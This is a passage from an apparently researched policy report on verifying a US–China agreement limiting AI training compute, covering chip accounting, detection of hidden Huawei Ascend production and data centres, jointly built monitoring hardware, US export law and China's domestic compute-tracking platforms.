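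Inspectors from a third country might be more acceptable, particularly in Taiwan. Baker and colleagues think that the inspected side may trust a third party more, but that it could take longer to set up and might be less effective, partly because it would lack a major power's intelligence services. The United States and China would also have to agree on inspectors who understand advanced chipmaking and have no stake in either country's industry, and there may not be many.

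Testing only finished chips would avoid much of the dispute over factories. Each government could take randomly chosen Ascend and Nvidia chips to a jointly guarded laboratory and compare them with the agreed layouts. Huawei and Nvidia would have to disclose at least the layout of their security modules, but SMIC and TSMC could keep their machine settings secret. The main gap would be key insertion, but the companies could probably program the keys at a separate site after the wafers left the factory, where inspectors could watch without entering either company's plants.

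## Could undeclared Chinese chip production be detected?

Inspectors with good access to China's chip factories could probably tell if Huawei hid a third of its output, about the share needed for a training run of 10^27 operations. They would probably miss the fraction of one per cent needed for a run of 10^25 operations. Without access, it would be hard to prove that Huawei had hidden even a third.

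China could end up with undeclared chips in four ways. SMIC could make more Ascend dies than it reports, a secret factory could make chips, someone could divert finished chips, or owners could omit existing chips from the first declaration.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an AI agreement into three problems: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips already outside it. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit on training is lowered, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. They also find that existing proposals focus mostly on the first problem.

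### Making the accounts balance

Nuclear inspectors have a method for checking quantities, called material accounting. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies it to uranium and plutonium. States report how much they have and where, and inspectors count, weigh and sample the material to check. The sum for any site is simple:

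unexplained amount = opening stock + arrivals and production − shipments − scrap − closing stock

The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, its estimate of the amount needed to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The equivalent for AI chips is the number needed for one forbidden training run.

If inspectors can check Huawei's 2026 output only to within 5%, they could miss up to 44,000 H100e, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for the year. That would be 88,000 chips if they were all Ascend 950s.

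| Training run | Time with 44,000 H100e | Error that would hide enough chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 22 months | 33% |
| Grok 4's size (5 × 10^26) | 11 months | 17% |
| 10^25 operations | 1 week | 0.33% |
| 10^24 operations | 16 hours | 0.033% |

The times assume the chips run at 40% of peak speed. They would be about 1.7 times as long at the slower rate Cunningham assumes for Ascends.

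A 5% error is therefore tolerable for a year or two under a 10^27 ceiling, but too large under a 10^25 one. The problem also gets worse as output grows, because 5% represents more chips. If Huawei reached Epoch's optimistic figure for 2030, a 5% error would amount to 600,000 to 900,000 H100e, enough for two or three 10^27 runs at once.

The IAEA inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a bomb. If a forbidden run takes a week, even monthly checks would reveal it only after it had finished.

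### Hiding output at a known factory

The easiest way to hide chips would be to overstate how many dies fail. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of the Ascend 950's size. Epoch's example defect density implies a 35% yield, so about 50 of them would work, enough for 25 two-die chips, or about 20 after packaging losses. If SMIC reported a 35% yield when the true yield was just under 37%, it could hide 5% of its working dies, and inspectors who only counted wafers would not notice.

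Inspectors could do better by watching the electrical test that separates good dies from bad ones, then watching the rejects being crushed. At these yields, Huawei's 2026 output would leave about 7 million rejects, and the good dies needed for the 44,000 missing H100e, if passed off as rejects, would make up only 3% of them. A "bad" die may also be usable with its faulty cores switched off, so inspectors should insist that every reject be destroyed.

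Inspectors can also check high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 has four HBM stacks, so 88,000 hidden chips would need about 350,000 stacks. That is over a third of the Chinese-made HBM that Epoch expects Huawei to use that year, and the missing stacks would be obvious in the accounts of CXMT, the main supplier.

This check doesn't work for the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's 2026 units, because a cheater could probably buy its more ordinary memory without being noticed. Packaging plants could report how many Ascends they assemble and how much spare capacity they have, but China's packaging industry is so large that these reports would set only a loose limit on undeclared production. For the 950PR, inspectors would rely mostly on counting logic dies.

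That count would have to cover every advanced wafer SMIC makes, for any customer, because Ascend wafers could otherwise leave the factory declared as phone chips. Baker suggests putting instruments on the chipmaking machines, tracking purchases of materials and monitoring the factory's exits. The United States and the Soviet Union each stationed 30 monitors at the other's missile plants, but wafers are much easier to smuggle out than missiles. One person can carry a standard box of 25 wafers, which would yield about 500 Ascends, almost enough for a 100-day run of 10^24 operations.

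### Would a secret factory stay secret?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that production is easy to watch because it depends on so few companies, mainly TSMC, ASML and the three big HBM makers. They also think a covert factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

The list of companies fits Nvidia's supply chain much better than Huawei's. An Ascend 950PR can have logic dies from SMIC, memory from CXMT and Chinese packaging, and SMIC makes those dies without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. Even with production concentrated at TSMC, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers there through Sophgo, so having a single factory to watch helps only if somebody checks who the customers are.

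China's own supply chain is also concentrated for now, since SMIC makes most of the logic chips and CXMT most of the HBM. Inspectors could cover it by visiting a few companies, if Beijing let them in. But it is becoming less concentrated as Huawei adds two factories, and Epoch AI expects the memory makers XMC, JHICC and Swaysure to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track, which only Beijing could order in China.

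A secret chip factory would probably still be hard to hide in the near term. Making the equivalent of 44,000 H100s a year would take about 4,400 wafers, or 2% of SMIC's current advanced capacity. But even a plant that small would need nearly every type of machine that a large one has, plus clean rooms, experienced engineers and a hidden supply of memory. Foreign toolmakers know where they delivered their machines, and their service engineers might notice if some disappeared.

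This source of information may not last. If the Match Act led to limits on maintenance, fewer foreign engineers would work in Chinese factories. Chinese toolmakers are also replacing foreign ones. Naura, for example, unveiled a machine for bonding stacked dies in March 2026. Foreign companies have no records of domestic machines, so export controls make production harder to count even as they reduce it.

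A hidden production line inside a known factory seems more plausible than a separate plant, because the power, chemicals and staff are already there. To detect one, Baker proposes comparing the building with its declared floor plan during and after construction, looking for undeclared machines, and checking purchases against declared output.

### Diversion after manufacture

Chips can also disappear between the factory and the data centre. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting which suggests that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. That doesn't prove smuggling, but a gap like this should prompt an inspection.

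Counting the hardware in a building is difficult because serial numbers can be copied. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen relayed a report that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other equipment. Inspectors would need an identifier that is harder to copy than a sticker, such as a key inside the chip.

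Baker proposes picking serial numbers at random and asking the operator to show inspectors those chips. Operators would have to keep each delivery for a minimum period, so that they couldn't claim a missing chip had just left. Inspectors would also watch old chips being destroyed, since a lab could otherwise report working chips as scrap. If DeepSeek falsely wrote off 5% of the 160,000 chips it plans to install in Inner Mongolia, it would have 8,000 to use elsewhere.

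Outside estimates are too imprecise to support an agreement that needs accuracy of 5%, let alone 0.33%. For example, CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

### The Ascends that already exist

Even perfect accounting that began with an agreement would miss the chips China had already made. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-designed chips already in use total 904,000 H100e, and Huawei is adding almost that much in 2026. Inspectors would have to reconstruct several years of production from records that Huawei had no duty to keep for them.

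Older chips are easier to check from outside because many of their parts were foreign. TSMC knows how many wafers it sold to Sophgo, and Samsung knows how much HBM it shipped. But the number of finished chips also depends on how many Huawei lost in packaging. If 85% of its packages worked, instead of the 80% that Epoch AI assumes, the HBM it bought before the export controls would have been enough for about 65,000 more 910Cs, or roughly 50,000 H100e. For a chip with an SMIC die and CXMT memory, there may be no foreign sales records.

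Tracing owners is also easier than finding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. They conclude that on the order of a million chips may be unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound is weak for China, because the world total is an estimate and would leave out any production that Epoch didn't know about.

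*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues' proposal with the 10^24 ceiling, would have governments require reports of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, then check sales records and interview technicians who know how to build data centres. This could work well against a Chinese company hiding chips from Beijing. But if Beijing were hiding them, the officials running the search would be working for the violator. The proposal lists secret projects on undeclared chips as a significant challenge.

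Compulsory declarations can still expose a state that lies. When North Korea first accepted full IAEA safeguards, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Syria said it had bought the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. To go undetected, a false declaration about Ascend chips would have to match Huawei's sales, its customers' accounts, and power bills across dozens of sites.

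### Can satellites find the data centres?

A large hidden cluster is easiest to recognise by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect clusters down to about 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which few buildings that small have. The chillers for 1,000 H100s look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

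The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that actively concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, although the larger size would be difficult to hide.

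Ascends should be easier to find because they use more power for the same compute. Epoch's figures for the Horinger data centre imply that a 950DT needs a little under 1.8 kilowatts and does half the work of an H100:

| | H100 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Power per H100e | about 1 kW | about 3.5 kW |
| Compute at a 10 MW site | 10,000 H100e | 2,800 H100e |
| Power for a 10^25 run in 100 days | 3 MW | 10 MW |
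| Power for a 10^24 run in 100 days | 0.3 MW | 1 MW |
| Power for 44,000 H100e | 44 MW | 155 MW |

This matters at one ceiling, 10^25. A run of that size on H100s could stay well below the satellite detection limit, while the same run on Ascends would be right at the limit, or above it if the chips trained as slowly as Cunningham assumes. A 10^24 run would be too small for satellites to detect on either chip.

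The advantage should last for a few years. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend of chips doing about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, which would bring Ascends to the H100's level in under three years. Huawei may take longer, since it plans to get most of its performance gains by putting more silicon in each package.

A violator could avoid the limit by splitting the chips across smaller sites. The missing 44,000 H100e would draw 155 megawatts, which could be divided among 16 sites of just under 10 megawatts each. Scher and Thiergart expect training across many sites to become practical at an acceptable cost, and give the example of 20 clusters of 5,000 chips. They think a state could easily afford it if it cost 30% more than training in one place. DeepSeek's failure to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips suggests training across sites would be harder with Huawei's software,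 at least for now.

Hiding Ascend chips inside an ordinary cloud data centre may be even easier. Satellite images would show the building and its heat, but most of the world's data-centre power goes to work other than AI, so the heat would not prove that the site held AI chips. Electricity records have the same weakness, and utilities would have to hand them over. A site could also stay out of those records by generating its own power.

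Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply other data-centre equipment, and warn that underwater sites would be hard to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously studied how detectable such sites are, and it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed for frontier training. Hidden data centres seem much more likely to be in ordinary buildings.

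### Tips, spies and whistleblowers

The IAEA's worst failures came from checking only what states had declared. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities undetected while under its standard safeguards. After Iraq came close to a bomb, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice. Baker found no known major failure under the stronger system, though few states had tested it.

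Inspectors still needed someone to tell them where to look. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, while in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War.

An AI agreement would need the same combination of tips and access. A satellite image of an odd building in Inner Mongolia can only raise suspicion, and Beijing could dismiss an American intelligence report as fabricated. A visit could show whether the building is making chips. But the American and Soviet arms treaties limited inspectors to declared facilities and left the search for secret ones to satellites and spies. China might well insist on the same limit, which would leave inspectors unable to visit undeclared sites, the gap that Iraq exploited.

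Whistleblowers could help detect every kind of violation, because hiding tens of thousands of chips takes many people. Information already leaks from China's chip industry, as the reports of CXMT's poor yields show. A secret state project would be riskier to report, since anyone who told foreign inspectors about it could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets. Beijing could promise immunity, but an engineer with family in China would have little reason to trust the promise. Interviews by inspectors would have the same problem, particularly with an official in the room.

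Whistleblowing would work best when a company was cheating without Beijing's approval, because Chinese authorities could then protect the informant and search the site. If the state itself were cheating, foreign governments would have to rely more on their own spies, foreign suppliers and people who had left China.

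## Could the two sides specify and build the verification hardware together?

The two sides could probably build devices that monitor the chips from outside, and simple versions need no scientific breakthrough. A shared security block inside both sides' chips would give more precise evidence, but it would take longer and would not cover Ascend chips already made. Neither approach relies on a root of trust that Huawei or Nvidia designed alone.

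Most of this hardware is still on paper. The published measurements come from Nvidia chips, and there seem to be none from an Ascend.

### One security block in both sides' chips

Engineers from both countries could write and review one open design for a small security module, which Huawei and Nvidia would each build into their accelerators. The module would hold the chip's secret key, approve its firmware and sign its attestation reports. The companies could keep the rest of the chip secret, except for the connections the module uses to control it.

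Baker and colleagues list such a design among the field's open problems, and treat getting it into leading chips as a further problem. The security experts they interviewed often favoured a dedicated module because it is simpler to secure. Nvidia's GPUs instead use a broader-purpose processor.

The engineers could start from Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022. Huawei can read the code, but Beijing would surely want changes, such as support for Chinese cryptography and a say in approving updates.

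SMIC and TSMC use different processes, so each would turn the shared code into a different circuit layout, and inspectors would have to image samples of both. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon once the chip is made. But a government that hid a flaw in the shared code to exploit it would leave its own country's chips with the same weakness.

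### Devices that watch from outside

External devices can work with existing chips, and their designers can put security ahead of speed, but the devices are less precise. Baker and colleagues think they suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. To keep errors small, inspectors might need one device per chip, or 1.5 million for Huawei's 2026 output alone.

| Device | What it checks | State of development |
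|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Detailed designs, but no full test |
| Analogue sensor | Whether power use matches the declared work | Bench tests on Nvidia GPUs |
| Sealed enclosure | Whether anyone has tampered with the hardware | A basic proof of concept under way in 2024 |
| Trusted cluster | Whether samples of the declared work give the claimed results | On paper |

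A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips, including the small programs (kernels) that run on them. Inspectors would re-run some kernels on secured chips to confirm that the instructions do what the operator says. They would then check that the sample is consistent only with the declared code. Baker and colleagues call this second check an unsolved problem. Encryption is another obstacle, because the tap records only scrambled data unless the operator shares its keys.

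Tapping only the links between the data centre and the outside world would be easier. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that computes a hash of everything going in or out. The inspector keeps the hashes while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, where rerunning the declared work would show whether it produced that data. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

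Nobody has tested the complete gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway is meant to keep the results of hidden training from leaving the building, not to prevent the training itself, so a lab that trained a forbidden model and used it only inside the building might escape notice. It also depends on guards and inspections to ensure that the building has no other way to communicate.

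### What a power sensor can and can't tell

Power sensors have the best experimental evidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a detector only to permitted activity (running a finished model or sitting idle), with no examples of training. It still detected all 188 training episodes hidden among the permitted activity, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

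At that false-alarm rate, a cluster of 8,192 chips would produce about 930 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate. Inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips and look for alarms from many chips at once, because a large training run needs many chips.

The detector also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration data. The detector then missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave the inspector no warning. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recording being made and regularly test the detector with training they had started themselves.

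More fundamentally, the permitted work in the test included no training. Under most of the proposed agreements, a Chinese lab could legally train models below the ceiling. A sensor would then have to distinguish permitted training runs from forbidden ones, which is much harder than distinguishing training from inference. The test also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, and no operator adapted its evasion methods to the detector.

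Inspectors could also use sensors to check whether the declared work explains all the time the chips were busy. Baker and colleagues give this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Inspectors would have to estimate utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. In 100 days, 8,192 Ascend 950DTs could do 1.4 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, or 1.05 × 10^25 at 30%. The difference is 3.5 × 10^24 operations, more than three times the strictest proposed ceiling on a training run.

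To be safe, inspectors would assume the higher utilisation, 40%. Huawei's software is immature, so an honest lab might reach only 30% and appear to have hidden a quarter of its computing. The two sides would need to measure real Ascend workloads together before either could rely on the formula.

### Sealed enclosures and a trusted cluster

Petrie and colleagues proposed the best-known enclosure, a sealed box that holds an accelerator and its secure processor. They call the design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. If someone tries to open the box, it wipes its secrets and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

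In 2024 the project was also building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, with the AI processor making up most of the cost. The prototype was a starting point for other researchers and was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that the secure processor could block the accelerator unless it receives new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. If both governments had to sign each update, Washington could stop every enclosed Ascend chip by withholding its signature, and Beijing could do the same to enclosed Nvidia chips. But the proposal would let owners return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size. A small maximum would still prevent large training runs, so each side might fear losing its biggest clusters in a crisis.

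A simpler enclosure could show that someone had opened it. Inspectors would check a random sample of seals, and a false alarm would lead to a visit instead of disabling the chip. China would probably accept this design more readily.

A trusted cluster is a small group of chips that both sides guard. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, while the inspected side controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. The cluster reruns randomly chosen segments of a declared training run and compares the results with what the operator reported.

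The verification hardware would not need much computing power. Re-running 0.1% of a 10^25-operation training run would take about 290 H100s one day at 40% utilisation. Memory may matter more, because training commonly takes around 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, like Meituan's LongCat 2.0, would need about 26 terabytes, or the memory of 320 H100s.

Choosing which chips to use is harder. Ascends supplied by Huawei could contain a hidden function that fakes the results, but Nvidia chips would not reproduce an Ascend's arithmetic exactly. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees said that simulating the Ascends in software could be about 10,000 times slower, so the one-day check would take 27 years. The practical compromise is probably to re-run most samples on Ascends and convert some of the code to run on the inspectors' own chips as a cross-check.

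Even two runs on the same type of chip can differ slightly, because the order of additions affects rounding. This problem seems to be shrinking. Cankaya and colleagues point out that DeepSeek has published software that makes its model's calculations repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

### Could taps keep up with a SuperPoD?

Taps inside a cluster would be hardest to make work in Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs into what Huawei calls a single logical machine. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists 2 terabytes a second of interconnect bandwidth per chip, and Converge Digest lists 16 petabytes a second for the whole system. If those figures count traffic in both directions, as chipmakers' figures often do, each chip can send about 1 terabyte a second and the whole system about 8 petabytes.

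Recording everything at that rate would produce about 700 exabytes a day. Hashing everything would be nearly as impractical, since the traffic would fill about 650,000 of the 100-gigabit links that Cankaya and colleagues use as their example. Actual traffic would be lower because the links are not always full, but recording or hashing all of it would still be impractical.

Sampling makes the volume manageable. Sampling one byte in a million would produce about 700 terabytes a day, which fits on around 30 large hard drives. A hidden run of 10^24 operations would use about 7% of the SuperPoD's capacity over 100 days. If it also produced 7% of the traffic, about 40 random samples would have a 95% chance of including some of the run's traffic.

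Inspectors would still have to recognise the data they captured. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Huawei Cloud, 2025) describes how any chip in the earlier CloudMatrix 384 can read any other chip's memory directly. A tap on a network like that might catch a block of numbers moving between memories, with no indication of which program requested it. It would be more useful to record everything that a few chips send and receive for several seconds, then re-run that step on the trusted cluster. Ten seconds of output from eight chips would be at most 80 terabytes.

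The SuperPoD's layout makes its traffic easier to tap. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* describes 128 computing cabinets with 64 chips each, plus 32 communication cabinets. Optical fibres connect the cabinets, and a passive splitter can copy the light in a fibre without reading or delaying the data. *UB-Mesh* (2025) describes a Huawei network design that favours direct links over switches. If the Atlas 950 uses that design, some traffic may bypass the communication cabinets, so inspectors would need to tap the computing cabinets' own fibres.

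These taps would miss traffic that stays inside a cabinet, but a single cabinet's 64 chips, equal to 32 H100s, would need about two and a half years for a run of 10^24 operations. To finish sooner, a lab would have to connect several cabinets, and the taps could sample the traffic between them.

Huawei claims that its SuperPoD has 62 times the interconnect bandwidth of Nvidia's NVL144, a rack of 72 chips with two dies each. That implies about 260 terabytes a second for the Nvidia rack, or 3.6 for each chip, which is more than an Ascend chip has. But each Nvidia chip does so much more arithmetic that, for the same peak computing power, taps on a SuperPoD would have to handle roughly ten times as much traffic as taps on the Nvidia rack.

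Far less data can leave an Nvidia rack than a Huawei cabinet. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster in which each Nvidia GB200 has 100 gigabytes a second for traffic between nodes, or 7.2 terabytes a second for 72 chips. A Huawei cabinet has up to 64 terabytes a second. Taps outside the Nvidia rack would be easier to build, but they would miss more. By Epoch AI's average for 2026, 72 Nvidia chips equal about 280 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10^24 operations in about 100 days without sending any traffic outside the rack.

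Under a ceiling that low, taps between cabinets would expose Chinese violations better than American ones, and Beijing would have good reason to object. Tapping the links inside the Nvidia rack would be difficult because they are proprietary and Nvidia would have to modify them. According to Converge Digest, Huawei is releasing the specifications of its UnifiedBus 2.0 links to industry partners, which could help an outside company design a tap for them.

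Taps on the outside links would be much simpler for both sides. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a card in each of the CloudMatrix 384's 48 servers that is the main exit to the rest of the data centre. A separate network can join several SuperPods, so inspectors would have to cover that too.

### Who would make the devices?

The operator of a data centre would worry that a verification device might spy on it or sabotage its chips, while the inspectors would worry that the operator had altered the device to give false readings. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same open design, keep it as simple as possible and develop it together if they can.

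The two governments could order more devices than they need from a jointly monitored factory. Each side would pick some at random to take apart, and the rest would go into data centres under both sides' seals. They could make simple sensors with an old manufacturing process that both countries have. Imaging experiments found every change in a 90-nanometre chip, so a sensor chip made that way would be far easier to check than an Ascend. A tap fast enough for modern optical links would probably need newer chips.

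The gateway from Cankaya and colleagues does not need a processor that both sides trust. Each side brings its own equipment, and optical splitters let each see what the other's equipment sends. A Chinese operator could check that an American hash processor was sending only correct hashes, and the Americans could check that the operator had not changed them on the way out. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the equipment combines the two. This seems a better fit for rivals than a shared chip, because a back door in one side's processor could not send data out without the other side seeing it.

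*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with a serious effort. Its scheme combines purpose-built verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked. Funding so far has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more broadly. The $4.1 million would buy about 200 Ascend 950DT chips at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes.

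### What nuclear laboratories have built together

Nuclear disarmament offers precedents for jointly built equipment. An inspector needs to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead without learning how the warhead works. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists worked on an "information barrier" that measured radiation from the container but showed the inspector only a green or red light. Both countries helped design it, so neither had to accept a finished machine from the other.

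American and Russian laboratories cooperated on a similar system for plutonium, which Russian scientists built and demonstrated at the Sarov nuclear centre in 2009. Building it in Russia helped assure the Russians that it would not leak secrets, but made it harder for American inspectors to be sure that nobody had rigged the indicator light. The two countries have not used it to verify warhead reductions under a treaty.

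There is little record of joint verification work between the United States and China. The two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories held technical exchanges in the 1990s, and in 1998 they demonstrated in Beijing methods of protecting and accounting for nuclear material. There seems to be no public record of a warhead detector that they built together. The exchanges ended amid American allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage.

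An information barrier resembles a trusted cluster that reports only whether a training run complied. But a radiation detector makes one fairly simple measurement on one object at a time, while AI inspectors would have to monitor thousands of chips running software that changes every week. The nuclear work is better evidence that rivals can agree on a design process than that they could finish AI verification equipment quickly.

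### What US law allows

American engineers generally need a licence to give Huawei technology that US export rules cover, because the company has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2019. But published information is mostly outside those rules, and Commerce lets companies share some technology with Huawei in bodies that write technical standards. The two sides could therefore do much of the work on a sensor or security block without a licence if they developed an open design in public.

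Putting the block into an Ascend would be harder. US rules from October 2022 restrict Americans from helping to develop or produce chips at advanced factories in China, even if the items they supply are not American. An American engineer who helped Huawei adapt the block to SMIC's 7-nanometre process would probably need a licence. External devices have a legal advantage because their designers don't have to help anyone improve the Ascend.

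But they do have to work with running Ascends. In May 2025 Commerce warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were likely to have been made in breach of US export rules, and that using them without permission could also be a violation. It said it did not intend to punish people who obtained a chip only to analyse its technical capabilities, for instance through destructive testing. An American laboratory could therefore probably take an Ascend apart, but it is less clear that it could run training jobs on a cluster to calibrate a power sensor.

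Commerce could remove most of these obstacles by licensing a narrow list of verification work. It has little reason to do so before the two governments start negotiating, but by then they would want equipment that has already been tested. Until Commerce issues a licence, researchers can test sensors and taps on Nvidia chips and publish the designs, and Chinese laboratories can repeat the tests on Ascend chips.

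## What does the Chinese state want to trace and control in its own AI chips?

Beijing wants to know where China's computing power is, who rents it and how much of it is in use, and it is building platforms to track this. It also steers state buyers towards domestic chips. There is much less evidence that it wants location checks or shut-off functions inside those chips, and no public evidence that it would share what it learns with foreign inspectors.

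A government that can track its AI chips may not want to monitor all of them closely. The more closely it monitors them, the more reason it may have to withhold its findings from Washington.

### What officials can already see

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for a national integrated computing network. The network is meant to let regions share computing resources on demand, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). Zhu's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (2025) reports that the first ten provincial-level regions had connected their platforms to the national one by August 2025. The purpose is mainly economic, since idle chips in one province could serve customers in another. But chips must be listed before they can be shared, so the network also gives officials an inventory.

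Under the national action plan for computing interconnection, each listed resource gets a code that records its owner, industry, location, type and specification. Under a construction plan for the network's nodes, a provider registers with a regional service centre, receives its code and files it with the national node. Monitoring systems then collect live information from data centres, cloud platforms and applications, and the nodes pass it to the national level. The telecoms regulator's local offices run the monitoring and use it for supervision.

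The action plan aimed to connect the public computing power of China's leading providers by 2026, and nearly all public computing power in the country by 2028. "Public" seems to mean capacity that operators offer to outside users. If so, a lab could keep its private cluster off the network, and the military would surely do the same. The codes also cover resources such as virtual machines and whole pools of servers, so they would not necessarily show how many Ascend chips are in a building.

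Some local platforms go down to the individual chip. A technical specification from November 2025 for the city of Xiamen's computing platform sets out what data centres report:

- an ID, brand, model and rated speed for each accelerator card, and the server that holds it
- the name, registration number and industry of each customer
- how much computing power each customer uses each day, split into domestic and Nvidia chips
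- how busy each customer's processors, memory and network connections are, hour by hour

These records could help enforce a limit on training. One example in the specification is a customer using 100 petaflops, or 10^17 operations a second. Assuming these are 16-bit operations and the chips run at 40% of peak speed, this customer would need about 290 days to perform 10^24 operations, the strictest limit among the main treaty proposals. Officials could therefore look for customers that used 300 petaflops for 100 days. Heavy network traffic would be another clue, although the records wouldn't prove what the chips were doing.

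The main weakness is that the operator's own software sends the reports. It also encrypts and signs them, which protects them in transit, but an operator could still invent a card ID or leave out a server. It is unclear whether data centres in Xiamen have to join, or how many other cities collect as much detail.

### Choosing chips for state buyers

Beijing has more direct control over what the state pays for. In late 2025 it issued guidance that new state-funded data centres should use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would judge more advanced projects case by case. Reuters' sources didn't know whether the guidance applied nationwide or only to some provinces.

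The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* cites Bloomberg on a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres. Domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, and state-owned companies such as China Mobile would run most of the sites. This would make Ascend chips easier to trace, even without new functions in the chips, because Beijing could order its own companies to report them.

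In May 2026 the state also extended its "secure and reliable" certification to AI chips. The first list has nine chips from seven companies, including Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910 and two from Alibaba's T-Head. All nine passed at Level I, according to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026). Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*, points out that two big designers, Cambricon and Kunlunxin, are missing. Companies choose whether to submit a chip, so their absence doesn't mean their chips failed. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* describes the list as a catalogue for state procurement.

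The list specifies which chips state buyers should choose but doesn't track the chips after the sale. Still, it gives Beijing a simple way to promote a governance feature, by making the feature a condition of certification. Any designer that wanted state customers would then have a strong reason to add it.

### The H20 episode

China's reaction to Nvidia's H20 chip in the summer of 2025 is the clearest evidence of how Chinese officials think about governance features. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration effectively banned its sale to China, then reversed the ban in mid-July.

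On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in its H20 chip and submit supporting evidence. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) gives China's laws on network security, data security and personal information as the legal basis.

The CAC gave two grounds for suspicion in its statement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". Neither is evidence that the H20 had such functions. The Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, and a company can know how to build a function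 without putting it in a particular chip.

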